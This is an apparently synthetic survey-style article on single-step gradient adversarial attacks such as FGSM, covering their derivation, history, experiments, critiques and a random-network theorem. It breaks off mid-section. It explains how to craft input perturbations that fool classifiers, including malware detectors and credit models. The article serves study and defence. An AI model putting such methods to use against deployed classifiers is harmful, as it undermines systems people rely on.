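# Single-step gradient-based adversarial attacks and the structure of their perturbations

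## What a single-step attack computes

A single-step adversarial attack changes a machine-learning model's input slightly to make the model give a wrong answer. The attacker calculates once how fast the model's error changes with each number in the input, then shifts those numbers in the directions that increase the error. Most research concerns image classifiers, where a change too faint for a person to notice can turn a correct label into a wrong one. The same calculation works on a credit-risk model, a malware detector or a program that sorts particle collisions, if the inputs are numbers and the error has a derivative.

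According to the US standards institute NIST (2025), two research groups independently discovered in 2013 that gradient-based optimisation could produce adversarial inputs for neural networks, and one of them, led by Christian Szegedy, ran an iterative optimiser on each image. In 2014 Ian Goodfellow and colleagues made the search faster by cutting it to a single iteration. Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is still the best-known single-step attack.

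### The vocabulary

A classifier assigns an input x to one of a fixed set of classes. The input is a list of d numbers called features. A greyscale picture of 28 × 28 pixels has 784 features, and a colour photograph at the size many image networks use has 150,528. The loss L(x, y) measures how badly the classifier does on x when the correct class is y, and it is low when the classifier puts a high probability on y. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower the loss, whereas an attack keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input to raise the loss.

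The input gradient g is the vector of derivatives of the loss with respect to each feature. *Adversarial Examples* (2018), a survey of the field, describes each component as the local rate of change in the loss when one feature varies and the others stay fixed. If the first component is 0.8, raising the first feature by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.008.

The attacker adds a perturbation δ to the input x, and x + δ is an adversarial example if the model gets it wrong. Without a limit on δ, the attacker could swap in a different picture. The attack therefore has a budget ε, which is the largest size δ may have, and a norm, which defines how that size is measured. The L∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any one feature, the L2 norm is the Euclidean length of δ, and the L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. All three are Lp norms, ‖δ‖ₚ = (Σ|δᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p), with L∞ as the limit for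 large p.

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the target model completely and can compute g on it. *Gaussian MRF Covariance Modeling for Efficient Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Sahu, Shukla and Kolter, 2020) describes this assumption of full access as impractical for most real deployments. An attacker without full access can compute the perturbation on a substitute model and try it on the target (a transfer attack), or estimate the gradient by querying the target many times.

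### The best step under each norm

The attacker wants the δ that maximises L(x + δ, y) while ‖δ‖ₚ stays within ε. Solving this exactly is hard. Even for linear regression it means maximising a convex function, which Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015), in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*, point out is not a simple problem. A single-step attack avoids the difficulty by replacing the loss with its linear approximation around x:

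L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + g·δ, where g·δ = g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + g_dδ_d.

The first term on the right does not depend on δ, so we only need to maximise g·δ. This is the first-order gain, the rise in loss that the linear approximation predicts. The δ that maximises it depends on the norm used to limit the size of δ.

**L∞.** Every feature may move by up to ε, whatever the others do, so the attacker can settle them one at a time. Feature i contributes gᵢδᵢ, which is at most ε|gᵢ|, and it reaches that value when δᵢ = ε·sign(gᵢ). The whole perturbation is the sign step,

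δ = ε·sign(g), with gain ε(|g₁| + … + |g_d|) = ε‖g‖₁.

A feature with a small gradient moves as far as a feature with a large one. This does not increase the perturbation's L∞ norm, which depends only on the largest change to any feature.

**L2.** Now the features compete, since moving one of them uses up length that another could have had. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives g·δ ≤ ‖g‖₂‖δ‖₂, with equality only if δ points the same way as g. The best choice is the normed-gradient step,

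δ = ε·g/‖g‖₂, with gain ε‖g‖₂.

*Lecture 35 Max-Loss Attacks and Regularized Attacks* (Chan, 2020) derives both steps this way for a two-class linear classifier with score w·x + w₀. The linear approximation is exact for this classifier, so both steps are exact solutions.

**L1.** The budget now limits the total movement across all features, and each unit of movement in feature i adds |gᵢ| to the loss. The best attack uses the whole budget on the feature with the largest |gᵢ|, for a gain of ε‖g‖∞. *Reverse Engineering $\ell_p$ attacks* (2022) gives this step alongside the other two, and its change to the chosen feature has the same sign as that feature's gradient. Lyu and colleagues omit that sign from the L1 case, which would move the feature in the wrong direction whenever its gradient is negative. When several features tie for the largest |gᵢ|, any split of the budget among them gives the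 same gain.

One formula covers all three. For any p define the dual exponent q by 1/p + 1/q = 1, so that p = ∞ goes with q = 1, p = 2 with q = 2, and p = 1 with q = ∞. The best step is then

δᵢ = ε·sign(gᵢ)·|gᵢ|^(q−1) / ‖g‖_q^(q−1), with gain ε‖g‖_q.

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, prove this form for any linear function. Hölder's inequality, g·δ ≤ ‖g‖_q‖δ‖ₚ, gives the upper bound, and substituting the formula for δ shows that the step reaches it. *On the human-recognizability phenomenon of adversarially trained deep image classifiers* (2021) derives the same family of steps with Lagrange multipliers.

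The exponent q − 1 determines how strongly differences in gradient magnitude affect the perturbation. Suppose one feature's gradient is 4 times as large as another's. At p = ∞ the exponent is 0 and both features move equally. At p = 3 it is ½ and the first feature moves twice as far as the second. The ratio is 4 at p = 2, where the exponent is 1, and 16 at p = 1.5, where the exponent is 2. As p falls to 1, the second feature's movement shrinks to zero.

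### A worked example with four features

Let the gradient be g = (0.8, −0.4, 0.2, 0.4), which has an L2 norm of 1 and an L1 norm of 1.8. Suppose no feature may move by more than 0.1. The sign step is (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, 0.1), with a gain of 0.18 and a Euclidean length of 0.2. A normed-gradient step of the same length gains more, 0.20, but it moves the first feature by 0.16, which breaks the limit. The attacker can fix this by clipping the first feature's change to 0.1 and leaving the rest, or by shrinking the whole step until the first feature fits.

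| Step | Perturbation | Largest change | Euclidean length | First-order gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign step | (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| Normed-gradient step | (0.16, −0.08, 0.04, 0.08) | 0.16 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| Normed-gradient step, clipped | (0.1, −0.08, 0.04, 0.08) | 0.1 | 0.156 | 0.152 |
| Normed-gradient step, shrunk | (0.1, −0.05, 0.025, 0.05) | 0.1 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Best L1 step of length 0.2 | (0.2, 0, 0, 0) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.16 |

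The normed-gradient step is stronger when both steps have the same Euclidean length, and the sign step is stronger when both have the same limit per feature. Both results follow from the choice of norm rather than from experiments. If a comparison uses the same ε for both attacks but measures it by L∞ for one and L2 for the other, the steps can differ in length as well as direction, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of direction. With ε = 0.1, the sign step here is twice as long as the normed-gradient step.

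The gain matters because a classifier's output changes only when its score crosses a threshold. For a linear classifier, Chan shows that the smallest L∞ budget needed to move an input to the boundary is the absolute value of its score divided by ‖w‖₁. Suppose the four numbers above are the weights of such a classifier, and an input's score must rise by 0.17 to cross the boundary. The sign step raises the score by 0.18 and succeeds, while the clipped step raises it by 0.152 and fails. Every step in the table would succeed on an input that needed only 0.10, so success rates measured on such inputs would show no difference between the attacks.

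### Spread-out and concentrated gradients

How far the sign step strays from the gradient depends on how evenly the gradient's size is distributed over the features. If no component is zero, the cosine of the angle between g and sign(g) is

cos θ = ‖g‖₁ / (√d·‖g‖₂).

In the example, the cosine is 1.8 / (2 × 1) = 0.9, which corresponds to an angle of about 26 degrees. The ratio of the two gains at equal length, 0.18 to 0.20, is also 0.9. *Fast Gradient Non-sign Methods* (Cheng, Song and colleagues, 2021) gives a two-dimensional case in which a gradient with components 0.5 and 0.1 lies 33.7 degrees from its sign vector.

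The cosine is 1 when all components have the same magnitude (a dense gradient) and falls towards 1/√d when one component is much larger than the rest (a sparse gradient). With 150,528 features, the lower limit is about 0.0026, or almost a right angle. Adam, Smirnov and colleagues (2019) refer to this limit in *Reducing Adversarial Example Transferability Using Gradient Regularization* when they say that the sign can turn the step by up to 90 degrees. Ordinary gradients need not come near it. If the components were drawn independently from a normal distribution centred on zero, the cosine would settle near 0.80 (37 degrees) regardless of the number of features. For the heavier-tailed Laplace distribution, it would be about 0.71 (45 degrees).

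In *signSGD*, Bernstein, Wang and colleagues (2018) define the density of a vector as ‖v‖₁²/(d‖v‖₂²), the square of the cosine above, and use it to predict when training a network on gradient signs will be as fast as training on full gradients. They found dense gradients throughout the training of an image network. These were gradients with respect to the weights, so they do not establish how dense input gradients are. *The Geometry of Sign Gradient Descent* (2020) also leaves the effect of density as an empirical question.

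When the gradient is spread fairly evenly across features, the sign step and the normed-gradient step nearly coincide, so the attacker's choice between them hardly matters. If the gradient is instead concentrated on a few features, most of the sign step's Euclidean length comes from changing features that barely affect the loss, while the normed-gradient step makes a few large changes that would exceed a per-feature limit.

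Cheng and colleagues regard the sign step's angle to the gradient as a defect, and they propose rescaling the gradient and clipping any components that exceed the limit. They argue that the clipped step is usually closer to the gradient's direction than the sign step is. This holds in the example, where the clipped step lies about 13 degrees from g. Its first-order gain is still lower than the sign step's, because clipping also shortens it. Hölder's inequality shows that no step within an L∞ limit has a larger first-order gain than the sign step. If keeping the gradient's proportions helps under such a limit, the benefit must come from something the single linear approximation omits, such as the curvature of the loss, the use of several steps, or a target that differs from the model that supplied the gradient.

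When an attacker computes δ on one model and applies it to another whose input gradient is h, the target's loss changes by h·δ to first order. Adam and colleagues point out that a step along g therefore has no first-order effect on the target's loss if h is perpendicular to g. A sign step can still change the loss, because h·sign(g) can be nonzero even then. For h = (0.4, 0.8, 0, 0), which is perpendicular to the g of the example, the sign step with budget 0.1 would lower the target's loss by 0.04. For other perpendicular gradients it would raise the loss.

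### Where one step is not enough

*Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* (2018) proves that, if the loss is smooth, the sign step and the normed-gradient step come within an error of order ε² of the true maximum for their norms. Halving the budget therefore cuts the error to roughly a quarter and halves the gain. The constant on ε² depends on how sharply the loss curves near x, and for a given network it can be large enough to make the guarantee useless at the budgets attackers use.

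A multi-step attack deals with curvature by repeating the calculation. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes a small step, recomputes the gradient at the new point, and steps again, moving the result back inside the budget whenever it falls outside. Each step requires one gradient computation and can be a sign step or a normed-gradient step, depending on the norm.

Comparing single-step and iterative attacks gives a rough test of the linear approximation. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) computes the cosine between the FGSM perturbation and that of a ten-step PGD attack on the same input. A low value means that the gradient at x is a poor guide to the loss further away, so the single step fails even though the budget may contain inputs with a high loss. Researchers call it gradient masking when a model's gradients become useless to an attacker in this way but nearby inputs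 can still fool the model. Adam and colleagues warn that small input gradients will also make a model look robust against a simple attack at a fixed budget, and they recommend reporting the gradient's norm with any defence.

Adversarial training, the most common defence, perturbs the training examples at each round to raise the loss, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed examples. NIST counts it among the few defences that have remained effective, but notes that it usually reduces accuracy on unperturbed data. Single-step attacks are attractive for adversarial training because they take relatively little compute. Lyu and colleagues estimate that adding one gradient perturbation roughly doubles training time.

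Lyu and colleagues also show that, while the linear approximation holds, such training in effect penalises large input gradients. Substituting the best step into the loss gives L(x, y) + ε‖g‖_q, where the attack's norm determines q. Sign steps penalise ‖g‖₁ and normed-gradient steps penalise ‖g‖₂. The L1 attack penalises only the gradient's largest component, which they thought unappealing, and they chose the L2 version for their main experiments.

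### What there is to compare

Two perturbations with the same gain can differ in direction, which the cosine with the gradient measures, and in how the change is spread across features. Every feature may move by the same amount, or a few may account for most of the change.

The derivation above also does not account for correlations between features, which a perturbation may follow or violate. *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations* (Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of credit applications, where the number of dependents is correlated with age. A small change to one without the other can produce an applicant who looks wrong even though each entry is ordinary. Such changes count as large if the plain norm is replaced with one based on the data's covariance matrix, which records how strongly each pair of features varies together.

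Success is the share of attacked inputs that a model gets wrong, whether or not that model supplied the gradient. Visibility depends on whether a person views the picture or a detection program analyzes it. A program may check the marginal distributions (the histogram of each feature taken alone) or how the features vary together. The sign step leaves a definite pattern that a program can test for, because before any clipping it shifts every feature with a nonzero gradient by exactly ε.

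## The fast gradient sign method of 2014

### The slow attack of 2013

The first adversarial examples for deep networks took a lot of computing to make. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, chose a wrong class l for each image and looked for the shortest perturbation that made the network answer l while every pixel stayed within its valid range. They could not solve that problem exactly for a neural network, so they minimised a substitute,

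c‖δ‖₂ + L(x + δ, l).

The second term is low when the network gives the wrong class a high probability, and the first penalises long perturbations. L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser, lowers the sum over many iterations, each of which needs a fresh gradient. The attacker doesn't know the right value of c in advance, so the whole optimisation has to run again for every value tried. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes this outer loop as a line search for the c that gives an adversarial example at the smallest distance. (Szegedy and colleagues write that they wanted the smallest c that worked, which looks like a slip, because a larger c gives a shorter perturbation.)

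The search succeeded on every image tested. Many of the tests used MNIST, a dataset of 28 × 28 greyscale images of handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1. The changes it found, with a root-mean-square size of about 0.06 per pixel, reduced the accuracy of two small networks to 0%. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable but left accuracy at 51%.

Some of the perturbations also fooled networks that had not been used to make them. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images into two halves and trained separate networks on each. Perturbations made using a network trained on one half fooled, 5.9% of the time, a network of the same design trained on the other half. When they scaled the perturbations up to a root-mean-square size of 0.1, the rate rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% for Gaussian noise of the same size.

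"Intriguing properties of neural networks" (2013) suggested that adversarial examples lie in "pockets" of very low probability. Random sampling would almost never hit a pocket, yet one would lie close to almost every image, much as a rational number lies close to every real number. This explanation attributes adversarial examples to the network's extreme non-linearity.

### The linear explanation

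Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they are too linear. They began by noting that an 8-bit image discards every difference smaller than 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier should not change its output when each pixel changes by less than that.

A linear unit can fail this test. Its output is w·x. If it has n weights with a mean absolute size of m, the sign step ε·sign(w) shifts the output by

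ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) = εmn.

The change per feature stays at ε however many features there are, while the shift in the output grows with n.

An MNIST image has n = 784 pixels. If ε = 0.1 and m = 0.1, each pixel adds 0.01 to the output on average, and together they add 7.84. In logistic regression, which turns a score s into a probability 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), this shift can take the score from −3.92 to +3.92 and the probability from 2% to 98%. With four features, the same ε and m would shift the score by 0.04.

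Random noise of the same size has a much smaller effect because its contributions mostly cancel. If every weight has size 0.1 and every pixel moves by +0.1 or −0.1 at random, the shift has a standard deviation of εm√n = 0.28, which is 28 times smaller than the shift from the sign step. For a photograph with 150,528 features, the factor is about 388. This explains how a network can tolerate heavy noise but fail on a faint perturbation, without assuming that adversarial examples lie in rare pockets of the input space.

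Goodfellow and colleagues compared the effect to "accidental steganography", in which a linear model responds to whichever signal lines up with its weights, even if other signals in the image are much stronger. They then extended the argument to deep networks. Designers choose components such as rectified linear units, which output either zero or a linear function of their input, because nearly linear networks are easier to train. Older sigmoid networks have curved units, but their designers tune them to operate mostly in the straight part of the curve. If deep networks behave this linearly, a perturbation computed from a linear approximation should also work against them. Replacing the weights w with the input gradient gives the fast gradient sign method.

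### The experiments

The best-known example is a picture that GoogLeNet, an image classifier trained on the ImageNet photographs, labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After a sign step with a budget of ε = 0.007, GoogLeNet labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, though the two pictures look the same to a person. This budget corresponds to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image after the network's input conversion. Goodfellow and colleagues gave no error rate for ImageNet as a whole. A later survey, *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), reports that FGSM caused a top-1 error of about 63 to 69% on ImageNet for budgets from 2 to 32 on the 0–255 pixel scale. The error barely changed over this sixteenfold increase in the budget, which is hard to reconcile with a loss that keeps rising linearly along the step.

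Most of the 2014 measurements used MNIST. The main model was a maxout network, in which each hidden unit outputs the largest of several linear functions. Confidence here means the probability the model assigned to its answer on the attacked images.

| Model in 2014 | Data | ε | Error under attack | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow softmax classifier (linear scores, one per class) | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
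| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |
| Logistic regression | MNIST, 3s against 7s | 0.25 | 99% | not given |
| Ensemble of twelve maxout networks | MNIST | 0.25 | 91.1% | not given |
| MP-DBM, a generative model | MNIST | 0.25 | 97.5% | not given |
| Shallow RBF network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |

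These networks are long obsolete, so their scores are only of historical interest. The logistic regression model's error rate was 1.6% on clean digits and 99% under attack. Because the model is linear, 99% is the highest error rate that any attack within the same perturbation limit could cause.

On MNIST, an ε of 0.25 is a quarter of the brightness range, so the perturbation is easily visible. Goodfellow and colleagues defended the choice by arguing that MNIST pixels essentially record "ink" or "no ink", so a classifier ought to tolerate changes that leave the two distinguishable, and people can read the attacked digits without difficulty. The budget is still about four times the root-mean-square change that L-BFGS had needed in 2013 to fool small sigmoid networks on every image. The networks differ, so this ratio is only a rough indication of how much larger a perturbation the attacker needs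 when using one gradient instead of many. On CIFAR-10, preprocessing left the pixels with a standard deviation of about 0.5, so an ε of 0.1 is about a fifth of a standard deviation.

The last three rows test rival explanations. Averaging twelve networks barely helped, which is evidence against the idea that adversarial examples come from the quirks of individual networks. Even perturbations aimed at just one member gave the ensemble an error of 87.9%. A model trained to represent the digits themselves, rather than only the boundaries between classes, also failed to resist the attack. The RBF network got more than half of the attacked digits wrong, but its confidence on its mistakes averaged 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean digits. It gives a class a high probability only near a learned centre, so it has almost no confidence in any answer far from all of its centres. However, it was a poor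 classifier, and attempts to build deep versions had high training error.

Goodfellow and colleagues took the success of an attack that needs only one gradient computation as evidence that networks are close to linear. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a single step also works on a curved loss if the loss is high enough where the step ends. An error rate of 89% is therefore compatible with considerable curvature along the way.

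### Training on the attack

The attack was fast enough to make adversarial training practical. Goodfellow and colleagues minimised the average of the loss on the clean input and the loss on the same input after a sign step, which they recomputed at each update using the current weights. On MNIST, this cut the maxout network's clean test error from 0.94% to 0.84%. They enlarged the network from 240 to 1,600 units per layer and trained it until the error on attacked validation images stopped falling. The larger network's test error averaged 0.782% over five runs. Without adversarial training, it overfitted and had a test error of 1.14%.

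Adversarial training reduced the error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%, though the network's average confidence on the examples it misclassified was still 81.4%. Two control networks trained on random noise gained almost no robustness. The error under attack was 86.2% for the network trained with +ε or −ε added at random to each pixel, and 90.4% for the one trained with noise drawn uniformly between −ε and ε. The arithmetic for the linear unit predicts this, since zero-mean noise has an expected dot product of zero with any fixed direction and rarely produces inputs close to the worst case.

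In the transfer tests, perturbations computed on the original network gave the adversarially trained network an error of 19.6%, slightly more than the 17.9% from perturbations computed on the trained network itself. An attacker with full access to a network should do at least as well as one without it. The gap is about 170 of the 10,000 test images, but gradient masking would produce this pattern, and later researchers found networks that resisted single-step attacks but failed against multi-step ones.

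For logistic regression the effect of such training has a simple form. With labels y = ±1 and ζ(z) = log(1 + eᶻ), the loss on the worst-case input is

ζ(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b)).

The formula in the 2014 paper also multiplies the ‖w‖₁ term by y, which would make the attack lower the loss whenever y = −1. Ordinary L1 weight decay adds a multiple of ‖w‖₁ outside the loss, so it keeps shrinking the weights even when the model classifies every example well. Inside ζ, the penalty fades once the model classifies an example correctly by a wide margin. In practice, an L1 coefficient of 0.0025 on the first layer kept a maxout network above 5% error on its training data, even though that coefficient was a hundredth of the ε that worked in adversarial training.

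### Steps that do not use the sign

Besides the sign step, Goodfellow and colleagues reported that rotating the input by a small angle towards the gradient "reliably produces adversarial examples". A rotation keeps the input's Euclidean length. For a small angle θ, it adds a vector of length roughly θ‖x‖₂ along the part of the gradient perpendicular to x. This is close to a normalized-gradient step with the component along x removed. They gave no angle or error rate for these attacks, so the results can't be compared with the sign step's 89.4% error rate.

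Training with rotations or scaled gradients lets gradient descent take into account how the attacker would respond to a change in the weights. FGSM doesn't allow this, because the derivative of the sign function is zero or undefined everywhere. "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" nevertheless reports a much weaker regularising effect from rotations and scaled gradients. Its explanation is a guess: "perhaps because these kinds of adversarial examples are not as difficult to solve". Without the step sizes, a reader can't tell whether the sign step had a stronger effect because of its direction or because it was longer.

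An appendix again uses the gradient without taking its sign, this time to make fooling images, which are meaningless inputs that a network confidently assigns to a class. The method adds a multiple of the gradient of one class's probability to an image of Gaussian noise. On CIFAR-10, it worked in 75.3% of attempts averaged over the ten classes, ranging from 24.7% for airplanes to 100% for frogs and trucks. The caption under the sample images instead describes a step using the gradient's sign, so it is unclear which version produced these results.

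### Directions and transfer

If the loss is nearly linear around an input, any perturbation with a positive dot product with the gradient raises the loss, so an attacker only has to move far enough in such a direction and doesn't need to find a particular point. Goodfellow and colleagues moved an image of a 4 along the sign of the loss gradient and plotted the network's ten class scores against the step size ε. The scores were piecewise linear in ε, and the network misclassified the image over a wide range of ε, giving the correct answer only in a narrow band around the original image.

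That plot shows one image and one network, but other work supports the conclusion. The survey *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2020) reports that Gu and Rigazio measured the supposed pockets and found them large and locally continuous. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) reports that Tabacof and Valle also found adversarial examples in large regions of pixel space.

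Goodfellow and colleagues also inferred that one perturbation should work on many different images. This is exactly true for logistic regression trained to tell 3s from 7s, because the method adds the same perturbation to every image of a 3 and its negative to every image of a 7. They asserted the same for deep networks without testing it.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" also uses linearity to explain why adversarial examples transfer between models. It proposes that networks trained on the same task all resemble the linear classifier that one would learn from the same data, so their gradients point in similar directions and a perturbation that works on one network also works on the others. This would also explain why different models often agree on the same wrong class, which is puzzling if each model is highly non-linear in its own way.

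To test the idea, they computed FGSM examples on the maxout network and ran the ones it misclassified through the softmax classifier and the RBF network. The softmax classifier chose the same wrong class as the maxout network 54.6% of the time, and the RBF network did so 16.0% of the time. Much of that difference arose because the RBF network made fewer mistakes. When only examples that both the maxout network and the other model got wrong are counted, the softmax classifier agreed with the maxout network 84.6% of the time, and the RBF network did so 54.3% of the time. If wrong answers were spread evenly over the nine incorrect digits, two models would agree on about 11% of these examples.

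The more linear model agreed more, as predicted, but the RBF network's 54.3% is also far above chance. Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that the RBF network too has a strong linear component, but accepted that linearity does not account for all of the shared mistakes. A simpler possible explanation is that some digits look alike, and a damaged 4 may resemble a 9 to almost any classifier.

### What later work disputed

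Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, disputed the argument from dimension. They argued that if weights and pixels keep the same distributions as n grows, the shift εmn grows with n, but so does the unit's ordinary output w·x, so their ratio stays constant. To check this, they enlarged the 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels by interpolation and trained a linear support vector machine at each size. Both classifiers had a 2.7% error rate. Fooling them on 99% of test digits took normed-gradient steps of length 4.6 on the small images and 31 on the large ones. The large images had about fifty times as many pixels but were about as hard to attack, with a root-mean-square change per pixel of 0.155, compared with 0.164 for the small ones.

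This refutes the claim that high dimension is enough by itself, though dimension may still matter. Interpolated pixels repeat what the small image already contained, so the signal that separates 3s from 7s grows along with the attack. If the weights are random with mean zero, however, w·x typically grows only as √n, while the sign step still adds εmn. A later proof that a single gradient step fools a network also assumes random weights.

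Tanay and Griffin also built a problem on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. Each image is 100 × 100 pixels. The left half is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier learns to ignore the left half and weight the right half evenly. Following the gradient from a black image turns its right half grey and then white, so the classifier changes its answer only when a person would too. Linearity is therefore not enough to produce adversarial examples, however many features there are. An explanation must also involve the data and the learned weights. Tanay and Griffin proposed that adversarial examples arise when the class boundary lies close to the data and tilts along directions in which the data barely vary.

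Tanay and Griffin's remaining objection is that the perturbations of the linear model and the deep network look different. Goodfellow and colleagues had found that the logistic regression weights bore no recognisable relation to 3s and 7s, but Tanay and Griffin showed that such weights look much like the average 3 minus the average 7. The resulting perturbations are smooth and plainly visible, whereas GoogLeNet's are faint and look like random speckle. If the two kinds of perturbation differ this much, the failure of a linear model on MNIST is weak evidence about deep networks on photographs.

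Another criticism tests whether networks are linear near an input. A network of rectified linear units is piecewise linear, so along any straight line it has finitely many linear segments. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, gave an algorithm that finds all of them. They found that an image and its FGSM counterpart lie on different linear pieces, and that the network bends more along the FGSM direction than along a random one. They concluded that the core assumption of the linear explanation is false.

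The claim that networks are locally linear is false if it means a single linear piece, but a chain of short segments with similar slopes can still lie close to one straight line, which is enough for an attacker. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024) presents theoretical and experimental evidence that networks are almost linear at the intermediate distances where adversarial examples occur. Its attack uses this assumption to choose which wrong class to target, and it beat the standard AutoAttack suite on several robust models while running more than five times faster. This is decent evidence that approximate linearity is a useful working assumption, if not that it causes adversarial examples.

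Another explanation for transfer locates the problem in the data. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) summarises the view that datasets contain "non-robust features", patterns that predict the label well but mean nothing to a person. Models trained on similar data would learn the same patterns and so share the same weaknesses. In support of this view, a model trained only on adversarial examples, each labelled with the wrong class it had induced, still classified ordinary test images well. This explanation is compatible with the one based on shared linear weights, since a linear model can only use what the data contain. Serban and colleagues found no universally accepted explanation in 2020, and the 2024 paper still calls the question open.

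### FGSM as a baseline in 2025 and 2026

The attack remained in use after the argument over its explanation faded, mostly because it needs only one forward and one backward pass through the model. *Evasion Attacks* (2026) recommends it as a light, interpretable baseline for teaching and benchmarks, with PGD as the stronger white-box reference. *Adversarial Robustness Analysis of Cloud-Assisted Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) introduces FGSM as the foundation of adversarial testing but generates its own adversarial samples mainly with PGD. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) uses FGSM as the primary gradient-based test in a task for AI agents, but cautions that robustness to it is "one attack surface, not the complete picture".

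Claims of robustness rest on attacks stronger than FGSM. According to *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), researchers usually report accuracy on clean data and under PGD, but many models that had looked reliable did much worse under AutoAttack. AutoAttack combines FAB, Square Attack and two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size (*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, 2026). Even research on single-step training uses these stronger attacks. For example, *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) scores its models with AutoAttack and with PGD at 10, 20 and 50 steps.

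Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SDM*, call FGSM the foundational gradient attack but leave it out of their comparisons, which cover PGD, AutoAttack and similar methods. They also point out that FGSM and PGD both work by raising the loss, but a high loss does not guarantee a wrong answer. In their example, one perturbed image had a loss of 1.196 and was still classified correctly, because the correct class had a probability of 30% and no other class exceeded 20%. Another had a lower loss of 1.057 but was misclassified, because one wrong class had a probability of 57%. On adversarially trained networks, PGD missed 1.5 to 3% of the examples in this way.

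A single-step attack can still reveal a mistake in how a stronger attack was set up. In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, Rajhans and Khawarev (2026) ran FGSM and ten-step PGD on small neural networks that detect phishing pages and malicious network traffic. FGSM lowered accuracy more, even though PGD is supposed to refine it. On the network-traffic data, accuracy averaged over budgets from 0 to 0.3 was 0.713 under FGSM and 0.761 under PGD with steps of 0.01. Raising the step size to 0.05 reduced accuracy under PGD to 0.679, below the FGSM result.

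Rajhans and Khawarev blame the clipping that PGD applies at small budgets. A simpler cause is that ten steps of 0.01 can move a feature by at most 0.1, so at the largest budget PGD could use only a third of what FGSM used in a single step. Rajhans and Khawarev recommend setting the step size to the budget divided by the number of steps, but then a feature reaches the limit only if its gradient never changes sign. With somewhat larger steps, a feature can still reach the limit after a change of direction.

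## A proof that one gradient step fools a random network

Goodfellow and colleagues supported the linear explanation with experiments on a few trained networks. In *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (2021), Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues proved a version of this explanation for networks with random weights. One step along the gradient, without taking its sign, reverses such a network's answer with high probability, and in high dimensions the step is tiny compared with the input. Daniely and Shacham had shown in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) that following the gradient continuously works if each layer is much narrower than the one before. Bubeck and colleagues dropped that restriction for networks with one hidden layer and replaced the continuous path with a single step.

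### The model and the theorem

The input x has d features and a Euclidean length of √d, so a typical feature has a size of about 1. The network has k hidden units and one output,

f(x) = (a₁ψ(w₁·x) + … + a_kψ(w_k·x)) / √k,

where ψ is the activation function and the sign of f(x) gives the predicted class. Each weight vector wᵢ has d independent Gaussian components with variance 1/d, which makes it about 1 unit long. Each output weight aᵢ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. A random network has no correct answers, so an adversarial example here is simply an input close to x for which f has the opposite sign.

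The attack adds η∇f(x) to the input, where η has the opposite sign to f(x). For an ordinary two-class loss, the loss gradient is parallel to ∇f(x), so this is a normed-gradient step with a budget of |η|·‖∇f(x)‖₂.

The theorem covers any fixed input x and any failure probability γ between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − γ over the random weights, a step no longer than C√log(1/γ) reverses the sign of f(x). The constant C may depend on the activation but not on d or k. The conditions differ for two kinds of activation:

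| Activation | Conditions on the width k and the dimension d |
|---|---|
| Smooth (not constant, with a bounded slope that changes at a bounded rate) | k ≥ C₁log³(1/γ) and d ≥ C₂log(k/γ)·log(1/γ) |
| ReLU, ψ(t) = max(0, t) | k ≥ C₁log⁶(d)·log(1/γ), d ≥ C₂log³(d)·log(1/γ) and d/log(d) ≥ C₃log⁴(k)·log(1/γ) |

The smooth case allows the width to grow almost exponentially with d. The ReLU case allows widths up to roughly exp(d^0.24).

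The bound on the step's length does not contain d, but the input's length grows as √d. A 32 × 32 colour picture has d = 3,072 features, so the input has length 55.4. A step of length 1 is 1.8% of the input's length and changes a typical feature by 0.018.

### Why one step is enough

The proof depends on the size of the output, the size of the gradient, and a limit on how much the gradient changes along the step.

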